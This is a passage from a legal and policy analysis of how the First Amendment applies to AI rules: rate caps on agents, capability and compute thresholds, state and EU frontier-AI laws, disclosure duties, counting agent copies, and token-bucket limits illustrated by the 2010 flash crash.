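The judge found Virginia's law content-based because of its carve-outs, not because it limited time. The gaming carve-out also hurt the state under the milder test. But without any carve-outs, the limit might have reached news sites and streaming services, and NetChoice would have had a stronger argument that it burdened too much speech. Legislators who write a rate cap face the same tradeoff. Each exemption reduces the burden on speech, but an exemption that names a topic triggers strict scrutiny.

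Virginia appealed to the Fourth Circuit, which refused in April to suspend the injunction because Attorney General Jay Jones had not first asked the trial judge to do so (Mealey's, *4th Circuit Denies Stay Of Injunction Preventing Social Media Law Enforcement*, 2026). In August it refused again, by two votes to one (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Rejects Virginia Bid To Enforce Social Media Time Limits*). When the court heard the appeal, one judge said the law had a "big brother atmosphere" and suggested that he would keep the injunction, according to Law360's *4th Circ. Judge Sees 'Big Brother' In Va. Social Media Limits*, though his remarks don't show how the panel will rule.

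### California, Ohio and Florida

Other appeals courts have reviewed similar laws and reached different conclusions, partly because the states drafted them differently.

California's SB 976 bars social media platforms from showing minors "addictive feeds", which select posts using data about the user, unless a parent consents. It also requires platforms to hide the number of likes on posts from users who are minors by default. In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit left the feed restriction in force without having to find it content-neutral. Whether a feed expresses anything depends on how the platform's algorithm works, and NetChoice had not shown enough about that to defeat the whole provision. The court ruled against the state on likes. Like counts are information, so a law that hides them restricts speech because of its content, and this one failed strict scrutiny. The rate cap also involves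 a number, but it uses the number to determine when an agent must slow down and does not stop anyone from publishing it.

Ohio requires a parent's consent before a child under 16 can open a social media account. The law survived in the Sixth Circuit in June 2026, though each of the three judges reasoned differently. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Yost*, Judge Clay (2026) found the law content-based because it lets officials consider a site's subject matter, music and celebrities when deciding whether children are likely to use it, and because it exempts sites where users can only comment on stories from established news outlets. Clay still held that the law passed strict scrutiny, because asking for consent is a small burden aimed precisely at children's unsupervised use of social media.

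Judge Ritz agreed that the law was content-based but thought it failed strict scrutiny. He could not see how a parent's one-time consent would prevent depression or lost sleep afterwards. Judge Batchelder doubted that strict scrutiny applied but did not decide the issue. She voted for Ohio because NetChoice had not made the showing needed to strike down a law in all its applications. Ohio therefore won even though two of the three judges found its law content-based and only one found that it passed strict scrutiny. NetChoice asked the court to reconsider its "egregiously wrong" decision, according to MediaPost's *NetChoice Seeks New Hearing On Ohio Social Media Law* (2026). Calvert (2026) also argued against the decision in *Flawed Appellate Decision Upholding an Online Parental-Consent Mandate Merits Reversal*.

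Florida's HB 3 bars children under 14 from holding accounts on platforms that it identifies by their features and by how much children use them. It covers platforms that play videos automatically, display like counts or have other supposedly addictive features, according to MediaPost's *Florida Can Enforce Social Media Restrictions*. It applies only if at least 10% of a platform's users under 16 spend an average of two hours a day or more there. The Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, held in October 2026 that the law is probably content-neutral. It noted that Truth Social, Donald Trump's platform, was just as likely to be affected as Instagram, according to MediaPost's *Florida Social Media Restrictions Likely Constitutional, Court Rules* (2026).

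In November 2025, a panel of the same court had let Florida enforce the law. The majority said the wording was not content-based and the state had no "content-discriminatory purpose", PYMNTS reported. Judge Robin Rosenbaum disagreed and called the law "plainly unconstitutional on its face", according to AEI's *Restricting Minors' Access to Social Media*. The trial judge whose injunction the panel lifted had also considered the law content-neutral, but thought it failed intermediate scrutiny.

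Florida's law is the most useful of these four as a precedent for a rate cap, because it determines which platforms it covers partly by hours and percentages. But the Eleventh Circuit's view does not bind courts elsewhere.

### A rate cap that exempts news agents

If a newspaper's agent sends an earthquake alert to 200,000 subscribers and each alert counts as one outside action, the rate cap would make the last subscriber wait more than five and a half hours. Legislators would be tempted to exempt agents that deliver news.

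That exemption would probably make the cap content-based. An official would have to decide whether each message was news, and a campaign or a restaurant writing to the same 200,000 people would still have to wait. Courts have found such preferences content-based in the robocall case and in the Virginia and Ohio cases. A court might also delete the exemption and leave the cap in place, in which case the newspaper would lose its advantage and no one else would benefit.

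Exempting news organisations instead of news would make the rule depend on who sends a message. The Supreme Court accepted a distinction between speakers in *Turner Broadcasting System v. FCC* (1994). It held that a law requiring cable companies to carry local broadcast stations was content-neutral because Congress had favoured the stations for how they transmit, not for their programmes. But an organisation counts as a news organisation because of what it publishes, so a challenger could argue that the legislature favoured these speakers for their content, as Virginia did.

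Exempting any message whose recipient has signed up to receive it would be safer. Alerts from the newspaper, the campaign and the restaurant would then all go out at once. The robocall ban has always allowed calls to people who agreed to them, and that exemption survived *Barr*. A sign-up exemption would not help a fire service that needs to warn people who never signed up. Legislators could exempt emergency services by name. That would still distinguish between speakers, but it would be easier to defend than an exemption for "urgent" messages because officials would not have to judge a message's content.

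### Limits on persuasive agents

Legislators who worry more about how convincing agents are than about how many messages they send might pass a law that lets an agent designed to persuade contact at most 1,000 people a day. The limit is numerical, but it applies only to a certain kind of speech. An agent that reminds patients about appointments could contact every patient, while one that urges the same patients to oppose a hospital closure would have to stop at 1,000 a day.

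Supporters could argue that persuasion is a technique rather than a topic, since an agent can argue for or against anything. They could cite *City of Austin*, in which Sotomayor noted that the Court had accepted some neutral limits on soliciting, even though an official has to hear what a person says to know whether he is soliciting. But lower courts still strike down rules on particular kinds of requests. The Eleventh Circuit (2026) held that a broad restriction on panhandling in Daytona Beach was content-based and failed strict scrutiny.

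The legislature's reasons for a law against too much persuasion would be an even bigger problem. In *Boos v. Barry* (1988), the Supreme Court struck down a Washington, D.C., law against displaying signs near a foreign embassy that brought that country's government into disrepute. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor explained that a government's reason for a rule isn't neutral if it is worried about how listeners will react to speech. Noise from a sound truck disturbs people whether or not they understand the words, but persuasion works only if they do, so a law limiting it is about the effect of the message.

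Legislators could instead limit a measurable practice, for example by forbidding any AI agent to start more than five conversations a day with the same person unless that person asks for them. The limit would apply to a political campaign's agent and to a carpet seller's, and officials could enforce it by counting conversations. Its sponsors would still need a reason for it that does not depend on what people might come to believe, such as protecting them from constant interruption.

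A law can be treated as content-neutral even if legislators had some content-based reasons for passing it. When Congress required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or stop operating it in the United States, some members feared that China would collect Americans' data and some that it would manipulate what they saw. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the law because it concluded that Congress would have passed it over the data concern alone. A state that limited repeated contacts would need similar evidence that it would have passed the law just to reduce interruptions.

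### Dangerous capability as a trigger

A legislature could also impose duties on a model's developer because of what the model can do, whatever its size. Suppose a law covers any model that could help a beginner make a biological weapon. An evaluator asks the model 100 questions about growing and handling dangerous viruses, and experts mark the answers. If the model gets at least 60 right, its developer must protect the weights against theft and may offer the model only to approved users. Applying this rule requires reading the model's outputs, so the developer will argue that it restricts speech because of its content.

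The developer can argue that "capability" might be the sort of stand-in for a topic that Sotomayor warned about, because the questions are all about virology and a model that got 60 cooking questions right would escape the rule. It can also argue that a developer could avoid the duties by leaving virology papers out of the training data, which would give the public a model that knows less about a lawful subject.

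A model that can teach a dangerous skill is dangerous because a person can read its answers and learn from them. *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) helps the developer of such a model. A federal law made it a crime to give foreign terrorist organisations material support, including training and expert advice. The plaintiffs wanted to teach a Kurdish group how to use international law to settle disputes peacefully. The government argued that the law regulated conduct and asked for intermediate scrutiny. The Supreme Court refused, because whether the plaintiffs broke the law depended on what they said to the group. They could share general knowledge but could not teach a specific skill. A law that covers a model because it can teach a dangerous skill looks similar.

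The government would answer that the evaluator reads the answers only as evidence of an ability, as an examiner reads a trainee pilot's written test. The law penalizes no one for an answer, and once it covers a model, the duties are the same whatever a user asks for. *City of Austin* established that a rule isn't content-based merely because an official has to read speech to apply it. The government could also cite *Corley*, in which the Second Circuit applied intermediate scrutiny to a ban on programs that unlock DVDs because the ban targeted what the programs could do.

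The comparison with pilots is persuasive for some duties but not for others. An examiner who fails a trainee keeps him from flying, which isn't speech. Requiring a developer to protect its weights against theft likewise doesn't keep answers from anyone, so a court would have little reason to apply strict scrutiny. But limiting the model to approved users denies everyone else its answers, and the government's reason is what some of them might learn. *Humanitarian Law Project* gives the developer the better argument against that duty, at least in a court that accepts that people have a right to receive AI outputs.

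Whether a rule is content-neutral also depends on the kind of capability that triggers it. To test whether an agent can break into computers, an evaluator can hide a random string of characters in a protected file and check whether the agent retrieves it. No one has to judge what the agent wrote, and an agent with this ability can do damage without teaching anyone anything. A rule triggered by this ability is much closer to the law in *Corley* and would probably be neutral.

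An evaluator could also avoid reading outputs in the biological case by comparing how many beginners complete a harmless laboratory task with and without the model's help. But the law would still exist because of what people learn from the answers, so the developer would keep its best argument that the law is not content-neutral.

The government might win even if the trigger were content-based. In *Humanitarian Law Project* the Supreme Court applied a more demanding test than intermediate scrutiny and still upheld the ban, deferring to the government's judgment about terrorism. The government's interest in preventing biological attacks is at least as strong, although it would have to show that restricting access to a model helps to prevent them. Legislators who don't want to risk losing in court could use a threshold of training compute, which officials can apply without reading any outputs.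 Its wording is clearly neutral, but training compute is a poor guide to how much information about viruses a model can provide.

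## Limits and duties set by scale

The European Union, California and New York all have laws that use the size of AI models to set duties for the companies that develop them. A company takes on these duties when it crosses a threshold, and many of them require it to publish something. None of the laws caps how large a model or its developer may grow. But telling a company what to publish raises a separate free-speech problem, even if the threshold that triggers the duty is neutral.

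### What the measures of size stand for

Legislators use training compute as a proxy for what a model can do, because models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable. The number of running copies indicates how much work a system can do at once, and how much damage it can do if all the copies share a fault. The number of users indicates how many people a fault would affect. Revenue shows which companies can afford evaluators, lawyers and security staff, though it is a weak indicator of danger.

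The four measures often give different results. A laboratory might train a very large model and run 50,000 copies of it on its own research without selling access to anyone. A test based on the number of users would miss this case, and one based on revenue might too.

### Estimating training compute

Developers usually estimate the training compute of a language model with a short formula:

C ≈ 6ND

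C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (in practice, the weights) and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) the model trains on. For each token, the computer multiplies each weight by a number and adds the result to a running sum, which makes two operations per weight. Working out how each weight should change takes about four more, for a total of six.

A model with 400 billion parameters that trains on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs

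6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

That is above a threshold of 10^25 but below one of 10^26. To reach 10^26 without enlarging the model, its developer would have to train it on about 42 trillion tokens.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give this formula for large "dense" models, which use every weight to process each token. Many newer models use only some of their weights for each token, so N counts only those. The guidelines also let developers estimate training compute from their hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieved. Using the Commission's assumed figures for Nvidia's H100 chip, 10,000 chips would take about 84 days to train the 400-billion-parameter model. An inspector with the computing centre's records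 could use this second method to check a developer's estimate from the first.

Estimates need to be accurate only to within 30%. A developer that honestly reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP may have used 1.17 × 10^25, so a model close to a threshold can be misclassified.

### The thresholds now in law

| Law | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^23 FLOP, if the model can generate language, or images or video from text | Keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training data |
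| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | Also notify the Commission, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents, protect the model against attack |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | Publish a basic report on each new model, report safety incidents |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations and over $500 million in revenue the year before | Also publish and follow a safety framework, publish summaries of risk assessments |
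| EU Digital Services Act | 45 million monthly users in the EU | Assess risks every year, pay for outside audits, give researchers access to data |

The EU's lower compute threshold is only an indication that a model is general-purpose. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech falls outside the rules. Above 10^25 FLOP, the EU presumes that a model is among the most capable and poses "systemic risk". The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing this threshold or of learning that it will. That can be before training starts, because developers book computing time in advance. The developer may argue that its model is not among the most advanced, but it can't avoid the classification by citing its safeguards. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

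A company that modifies someone else's model can also take on duties. According to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, the usual test is whether the modification uses more than a third of the compute used for the original. Andrš (2026) warns in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may also cover models their developers never release. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives the example of internal use that is essential to a service for others.

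Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems, but *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that it did not roll back anything already in force.

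The Digital Services Act governs online platforms and search engines, so it applies to a chatbot only if the chatbot counts as one of those. Platforms publish their own user counts every six months, and the Commission designates those with at least 45 million monthly users, about a tenth of the EU's population. The fashion retailer Zalando challenged its designation. About 83 million people a month used its site, but Zalando argued that only about 31 million should count, because the Act concerns goods from outside sellers and Zalando sold much of the stock itself. The EU's General Court ruled against it in September 2025, holding that the Commission could count every visitor because Zalando could not show which ones had seen outside sellers' listings.

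SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The 400-billion-parameter model falls outside both laws but well inside the EU's.

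The text of SB 53, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts later fine-tuning towards the threshold of 10^26 operations. Its revenue test includes companies under common control, so a large firm cannot stay below the $500 million threshold by putting its AI laboratory in a subsidiary with no revenue. Penalties of up to $1 million per violation apply only to developers above that threshold. A start-up that had spent billions on a frontier model but earned little would still have to publish the basic report and disclose incidents, but the law sets no civil penalty for failing to do so.

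The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies most of this, including the limit on who pays penalties, but raises the maximum to $3 million for repeat violations. Developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. University research is exempt. Before a large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, it must also file a statement about its ownership and contacts and pay a share of the regulator's costs. The law lists no grounds on which officials may refuse a filing, whereas Lockport's police chief could silence any loudspeaker he disliked. This difference weakens the argument that the filing requirement is a licence, and therefore a prior restraint.

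The 10^26 figure comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. The order required developers to tell the government about training runs above that size and to share their safety test results. In May 2025 the Trump administration also dropped a Biden-era export rule that used the same number to decide which unpublished weights needed a licence to leave the country. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the order's threshold is still the reference point for most state bills.

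### How well compute tracks capability

The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) describes the Act as regulating general-purpose models "according to their capabilities", but developers count the arithmetic operations used in training, known as compute. The European Commission concedes that compute is "an imperfect proxy" but defends using it because it combines the size of a model and the amount of its training data in one number, which a developer can estimate before there is a model to test.

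Training compute has become a worse proxy for capability as training has become more efficient. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which roughly matched OpenAI's best public reasoning model on several tests of mathematics and coding. R1's base model uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU's higher threshold and a thirtieth of California's. Researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks such figures, estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language modelling was halving about every eight months. If that continued, performance that takes 10^26 FLOP to reach today would take 10^25 in a little over two years.

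Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, can also keep a capable model below a threshold. Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model generates 10 trillion tokens of private training text for a model with 30 billion parameters. Generating a token takes about two operations per weight, because the weights aren't adjusted, so producing the text takes 8 × 10^24 FLOP. Training the small model on it takes another 1.8 × 10^24. The EU's guidelines count both figures, but not the 3.6 × 10^25 used to train the large model. The total is 9.8 × 10^24, just under the EU threshold. If the developer discarded half of the generated text, it would need to generate twice as much, and the total would be nearly 1.8 × 10^25.

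An early version of New York's RAISE Act covered distilled models that cost at least $5 million in compute. CSIS suggests that DeepSeek prompted this provision, and argues that the provision would have missed small, powerful models made with other techniques. Legislators eventually dropped the provision.

None of the thresholds counts computation used after release. Many current models work through a problem at length before answering, and the same model can solve harder problems if the operator pays for more computation at that stage. A developer could therefore train a model below a threshold and make up some of the lost capability at run time, though only for customers willing to pay for it.

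The list of models above 10^26 FLOP also fits badly with what people were worried about in 2026. As of May, according to CSIS, Epoch AI tracked three such models, all from 2025: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The list did not include Anthropic's Mythos, whose ability to find thousands of software vulnerabilities prompted the White House to consider reviewing models before release. Mythos may well be above the threshold, since the list depends on outside estimates. But Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for the weaker GPT-4.5, so the most capable model isn't always the one trained with the most compute.

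A large amount of compute is still good evidence that a model is capable, though a model with less may be capable too. Compute is therefore a reasonable way to choose which models to examine more closely, provided someone can add the ones it misses. The Commission has that power. California considered a slower process, in which the attorney general would have reported on dangerous smaller developers and the legislature would have decided whether to cover them, but left it out of the final law. Instead, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. It must consider whether anyone other than the developer can verify who is covered, and the confusion over Mythos suggests that no one else can yet.

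### Regulating companies instead of models

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), proposed dropping model thresholds and regulating the companies that do the most advanced AI work. They argued that many risks come from what a company does across all its models, such as how it guards research secrets and uses models internally before release. The trigger might be annual spending of, say, $1 billion on AI research and development, which would be hard to hide even for a company that can distil a model to get below 10^25 FLOP.

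Company-based regulation can miss a small company that builds or modifies a dangerous model. Governor Newsom made a similar objection when he vetoed SB 1047, warning that a law aimed at only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". This problem would be more serious if capable models became cheap enough for anyone to train, and less serious if the most dangerous abilities continued to appear first at a few rich laboratories.

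SB 53 and the RAISE Act combine the two approaches, since their heaviest duties apply only to large models made by large companies. A bill pending in Michigan goes further towards company-based regulation. It would cover a model that cost as little as $5 million in compute if its developer had spent more than $100 million on computing for models in the past year. The bill would therefore cover a model whose last training run was cheap but which came from a long and expensive research programme.

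### Duties to publish

American courts are normally as suspicious of laws that compel speech as of laws that restrict it. A law that requires a company to publish particular information dictates the content of its speech, so courts start from strict scrutiny even if a neutral count of operations determines when the law applies. They are more lenient towards laws regulating commercial speech, such as advertising. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) sets out the two tests available for commercial speech.

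The milder test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, had advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that Ohio could require him to mention those costs. Under *Zauderer*, the government can require a "purely factual and uncontroversial" disclosure if it reasonably relates to a substantial interest and does not unduly burden the speaker. Most disclosure laws reviewed under this test survive. The stricter test, from *Central Hudson*, is a form of intermediate scrutiny that requires a law to directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary.

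*National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (*NIFLA*, 2018) made *Zauderer* harder to use. California had required pregnancy centres that oppose abortion to post notices about services the state offers, including abortion. The Supreme Court struck the law down, partly because abortion is a controversial topic. The Ninth Circuit has since extended that reasoning beyond politics, rejecting cancer warnings for two chemicals, acrylamide and glyphosate, because scientists disagreed about the danger.

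Two Ninth Circuit rulings from 2024 are particularly relevant to SB 53. In one, the court blocked a law that made social media companies report how they handle categories such as hate speech and misinformation. It suggested that California could require a company to publish its existing policies, but not to discuss contested topics of the state's choosing. In the other, it blocked a requirement that online services assess how their products might expose children to harmful content and explain what they would do about it. The court applied strict scrutiny because businesses had to give opinions about a risk, even though the reports would have gone to the state in confidence.

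SB 53's basic report should survive a compelled-speech challenge. It covers facts that help customers compare products, such as a model's release date, supported languages and intended uses. The summaries of risk assessments are more vulnerable. A large developer must assess whether its model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to a billion dollars in damage, through certain kinds of incident, and publish a summary. The developer could argue that experts disagree about these dangers, as they did about glyphosate, and that the state is forcing it to express an opinion on them.

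California's best answer is that the developer chooses what to say. The developer sets its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, describes its own precautions and may redact trade secrets. It may also say that the risk is negligible, if it does so in good faith and on reasonable grounds. The pregnancy centres had no such freedom, because California wrote their notices. The state can also point out that the major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily. But the services in the children's case also chose their own words, and they won. California would have to persuade the court that saying whether a model can help make a nerve agent is less like an editorial judgment than saying what is harmful to children.

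A lawsuit over a different California law may settle which test applies. AB 2013 requires developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data, and xAI sued to block it. On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to do so. As Sokhansanj and Arnold explain, he thought the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people compare the models on sale. He chose *Central Hudson* over *Zauderer* because the law was not about misleading advertisements. He also warned that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing" later. The company appealed to the Ninth Circuit.

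If *Central Hudson* governs SB 53, the argument will be about whether the public needs to see the summaries. A developer could propose sending them only to the state, as SB 53 already lets developers do with assessments of internal use. California would reply that outside researchers can find mistakes a small state office would miss.

New York may have an easier time defending almost the same text. A challenge to the RAISE Act in federal court there would go to the Second Circuit, which has applied *Zauderer* to laws unrelated to deception. In 2009, it upheld New York City's rule that chain restaurants must post calorie counts. But New York requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic in the framework, while California requires them only to describe their approach.

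Legislators can avoid most of these problems by imposing size-based duties that do not require public statements. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators who want disclosure to ask for facts instead of judgments. That would make a law easier to defend in court, but the facts disclosed may do little to help the public judge whether a model is dangerous.

### Laws that burden only a few firms

A challenger could also object that these laws single out a few companies. The leading case is *Minneapolis Star & Tribune Co. v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983). Minnesota taxed the paper and ink that newspapers used but exempted the first $100,000 worth a year. In 1974 only 14 of the state's 388 paid newspapers owed anything, and the Star and Tribune's publisher paid about two-thirds of the total. The Supreme Court struck the tax down because the state had created a special tax for the press,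 and the exemption left a handful of large papers paying nearly all of it. A government could use such a tax to threaten those papers, and the Court ruled against Minnesota without finding that it had meant to punish anyone.

An earlier case shows why the Court was worried. In the 1930s Louisiana taxed the advertising revenue of newspapers that sold more than 20,000 copies a week. The threshold was neutral on its face, but 12 of the 13 papers above it opposed the state's political boss, Huey Long. The Court struck down that tax as well, in *Grosjean v. American Press Co.* (1936).

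*Turner Broadcasting* limits this line of cases. Cable companies complained that Congress had imposed duties on them and not on other media. The Court answered that a law may treat one medium differently because of a special characteristic of that medium. A cable operator controlled the wire into a subscriber's home and could shut out local stations, which a newspaper cannot do to its rivals. The duties also applied to almost every cable system in the country, with lighter terms for the smallest. The Court went further in the TikTok case and upheld a law that named a single company, partly because of the app's scale and the amount of data it collected.

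The compute threshold fits *Turner* fairly well. California can argue that models trained with more than 10^26 operations are more likely to have the dangerous abilities it is worried about, and that this is a special characteristic of those models. The evidence from distillation and cheap training weakens that argument, but intermediate scrutiny doesn't require the threshold to match the danger perfectly.

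The revenue threshold is closer to Minnesota's ink exemption. Two developers can train equally capable models, yet only the one with more than $500 million in revenue has to publish a safety framework. California's stated reason is to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. That justifies exempting a company with a weak model, but not a company with a frontier model and less revenue. The state could add that a large company's models reach more people and that a large company can more easily afford to comply. A court would probably accept this reasoning for a safety law that is not aimed at the press, unless someone showed that the legislature chose the threshold to target companies it disliked.

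New York's fee is the provision most like the ink tax. The state divides the cost of its AI office among the large frontier developers, and if CSIS's list from May were complete, only two companies would share it. Unlike the ink tax, the fee pays for supervising the companies that owe it. In *Cox v. New Hampshire* (1941), the Supreme Court let a town charge marchers for the cost of licensing and policing a parade, so New York's fee should survive a First Amendment challenge if it covers only what the office spends on this law. A developer challenging the fee would also have to show that the First Amendment covers what it does with its models, because *Minneapolis Star* doesn't stop a state from charging a few large firms for something other than speech.

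### Counting copies

The effect of the sample rule's threshold of 10,000 copies depends on what counts as a copy. A group of chips loaded with one copy of a model's weights can work on hundreds of tasks at once. An operator with 50 such groups, each handling 400 tasks, has 50 copies of the weights but runs 20,000 agents. The operator is at twice the threshold if the rule counts tasks in progress, but far below it if the rule counts copies of the weights.

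Counting tasks fits the rule's purpose better, since each task can involve a different customer's accounts and go wrong in its own way. But a task count would include an agent that is only waiting overnight for a supplier's reply. It could also count a job divided among 20 helpers as one task, even though each helper can send messages and make payments. The rule should probably ignore the idle agent and count all the helpers.

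A count of tasks in progress also falls when agents get faster. The average count is the number of tasks started each hour multiplied by the hours each one takes. An operator that starts 60,000 ten-minute tasks an hour has 10,000 in progress. If a new model finishes each task in five minutes, the count drops to 5,000, although the agents do just as much. A legislature worried about total activity should therefore count outside actions, as the rate cap does. The copies threshold makes more sense as protection against shared faults, because a bad update can affect every running copy at once.

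Only the operator can make the count reliably. A cloud company that rents out the chips can see how busy they are, but not how many tasks they are running. A developer that sells access to its model sees requests, but may be unable to tell one agent making 100 requests from 100 agents making one each. If the operator has downloaded the weights and runs them on its own machines, neither the cloud company nor the developer sees anything.

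A regulator would therefore have to rely on operators' own figures and audit them, much as the EU does with compute and users. The Zalando ruling suggests that the regulator could encourage good records by counting all of an operator's agents unless the operator can show which were idle. Counting affiliates together, as SB 53 does, would deal with an operator that divided 40,000 agents among ten subsidiaries. It would not help with 40,000 unrelated people who each run one copy of the same downloaded model, even if all the copies had the same flaw. Only a duty on the model's developer before it releases the weights could address that.

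The rule would also need to set a period for counting agents. A monthly average would spare an airline that needs 15,000 agents for one day after a storm. But an operator that ran 200,000 agents for four hours would average only about 1,100 over the month, so the rule would need a separate limit on the peak number of agents.

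## Limits on the rate of action

One faulty agent can do more damage in a minute than 50,000 that work properly. Rate limits address this risk, which size thresholds miss. Engineers have used rate limits on computer networks for decades, and financial regulators have spent years trying to contain the damage from fast automated trading.

### The token bucket

The sample rate cap is a "token bucket", a method of controlling network traffic. *Token Bucket Rate Limiting*, a textbook chapter, describes an imaginary bucket that fills with tokens at a steady rate. The bucket can hold at most *b* tokens and gains *r* tokens a second until it is full. Each action uses one token, and an agent that finds the bucket empty has to wait. At the start of any period the bucket holds no more than *b* tokens, and over the next *t* seconds it gains no more than *rt*, so

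actions in *t* seconds ≤ *b* + *rt*.

*Tspecs and Flowspecs* gives the same bound for data sent over a network. In the sample cap, *r* is 10 actions per second and *b* is 100 actions, so an operator can take at most 700 actions in the first minute. If it continues at full speed, it can take 600 in each later minute. An empty bucket takes ten idle seconds to refill.

A limit of 700 actions per clock minute would be much looser than the token bucket, which allows at most 120 actions in any two seconds. An operator could take 1,400 actions in two seconds under the clock-minute limit, with 700 in the last second of one minute and 700 in the first second of the next.

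The cap limits how many mistakes an agent can make before someone stops it. If stopping it takes *T* seconds, the agent can take at most *b* + *rT* wrong actions. Over five minutes that is 3,100, whereas an uncapped agent taking 1,000 actions a second could take 300,000. The cap doesn't limit the size of each mistake, because a $50 million transfer uses one token, the same as a $5 transfer.

Legislators could require more tokens for larger actions, so that an email to 500 people uses 500. A bucket that holds at most 100 tokens would never have enough for that email, so the operator would have to send it in batches, or the rule would have to let the token balance fall below zero. Either way, after using the 100 stored tokens, the full mailing would use up the new tokens from the next 40 seconds.

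Where the regulator counts actions also matters. According to the textbook chapter, congestion can bunch together packets that the sender spaced correctly, and it would be unfair to blame the sender for this. Similarly, an agent might send ten emails a second, but 2,000 could arrive at once after a mail server recovers from a fault. The fairest place to count is therefore where actions leave the operator's systems, but the records made there belong to the operator.

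### One operator with many accounts

An operator that divides its agents among *k* accounts, each with its own bucket, can take *k*(*b* + *rt*) actions. Ten subsidiaries with one account each could take 7,000 actions in the first minute and 100 a second after that. The cap therefore has to apply to the operator as a whole, and whoever enforces it has to know which accounts belong to that operator.

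Counting affiliates together, as SB 53 does, would stop a company from multiplying its allowance through subsidiaries, but it would not stop a person from opening 30 accounts under invented names. Banks check their customers' identities, but most email and web services do not. The operator also needs a single count of its agents' actions. If the agents run in two data centres, they must all check a shared counter before each action, or the operator must split the allowance in half, which can leave part of one centre's share unused when the other has run out.

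The hardest case is a company that hosts agents for other people. Suppose it has 100,000 customers. If the host counts as the operator, its customers share the limit of ten actions a second, and each customer's agent can act about once every three hours. If each customer counts as an operator, together they can take a million actions a second, and one bad software update could make all their agents act at once.

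Stockbrokers have a similar problem when they let customers send orders under the broker's own market identifier, because one customer's "master" account may have sub-accounts used by many traders the broker has never met. Markets Media's *Market Access Rule Stirs Debate* reported that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, had issued a risk alert about these arrangements. The SEC makes the broker responsible for all trading under its identifier and requires limits both for each customer and for the broker as a whole. A law on agents could copy this by giving each customer a small allowance and the host a larger one to cover them all.

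### The 2010 flash crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by more than 5% within minutes and then quickly recovered. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues studied the market for E-mini futures on the S&P 500 share index, where the trouble had started, according to the official investigation. A mutual fund company had set a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at a target rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

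The fund was in effect using a rate limit that rose with market activity. As other traders bought and sold more, the program sold faster, and it sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes. The traders who normally buy contracts and resell them the same day never held more than 6,000 between them. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the fastest of these traders did not change how they traded when prices collapsed. The selling exceeded what they were willing to hold. A fixed cap avoids the feedback in the fund's program, but a cap on the number of orders would not limit the number of contracts in each order.

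At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange automatically paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but the exchange executed none until it held an auction to set a new price. The price then steadied and began to recover. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, said the pause had given traders time to supply the orders the market needed.

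That is a company's account of its own safeguard in a single event, but what happened to individual shares gives it some support. They had no market-wide pause of this kind, and many kept falling while the futures were recovering. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level. The exchanges cancelled those trades after the market closed.

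### Knight Capital and the market access rule

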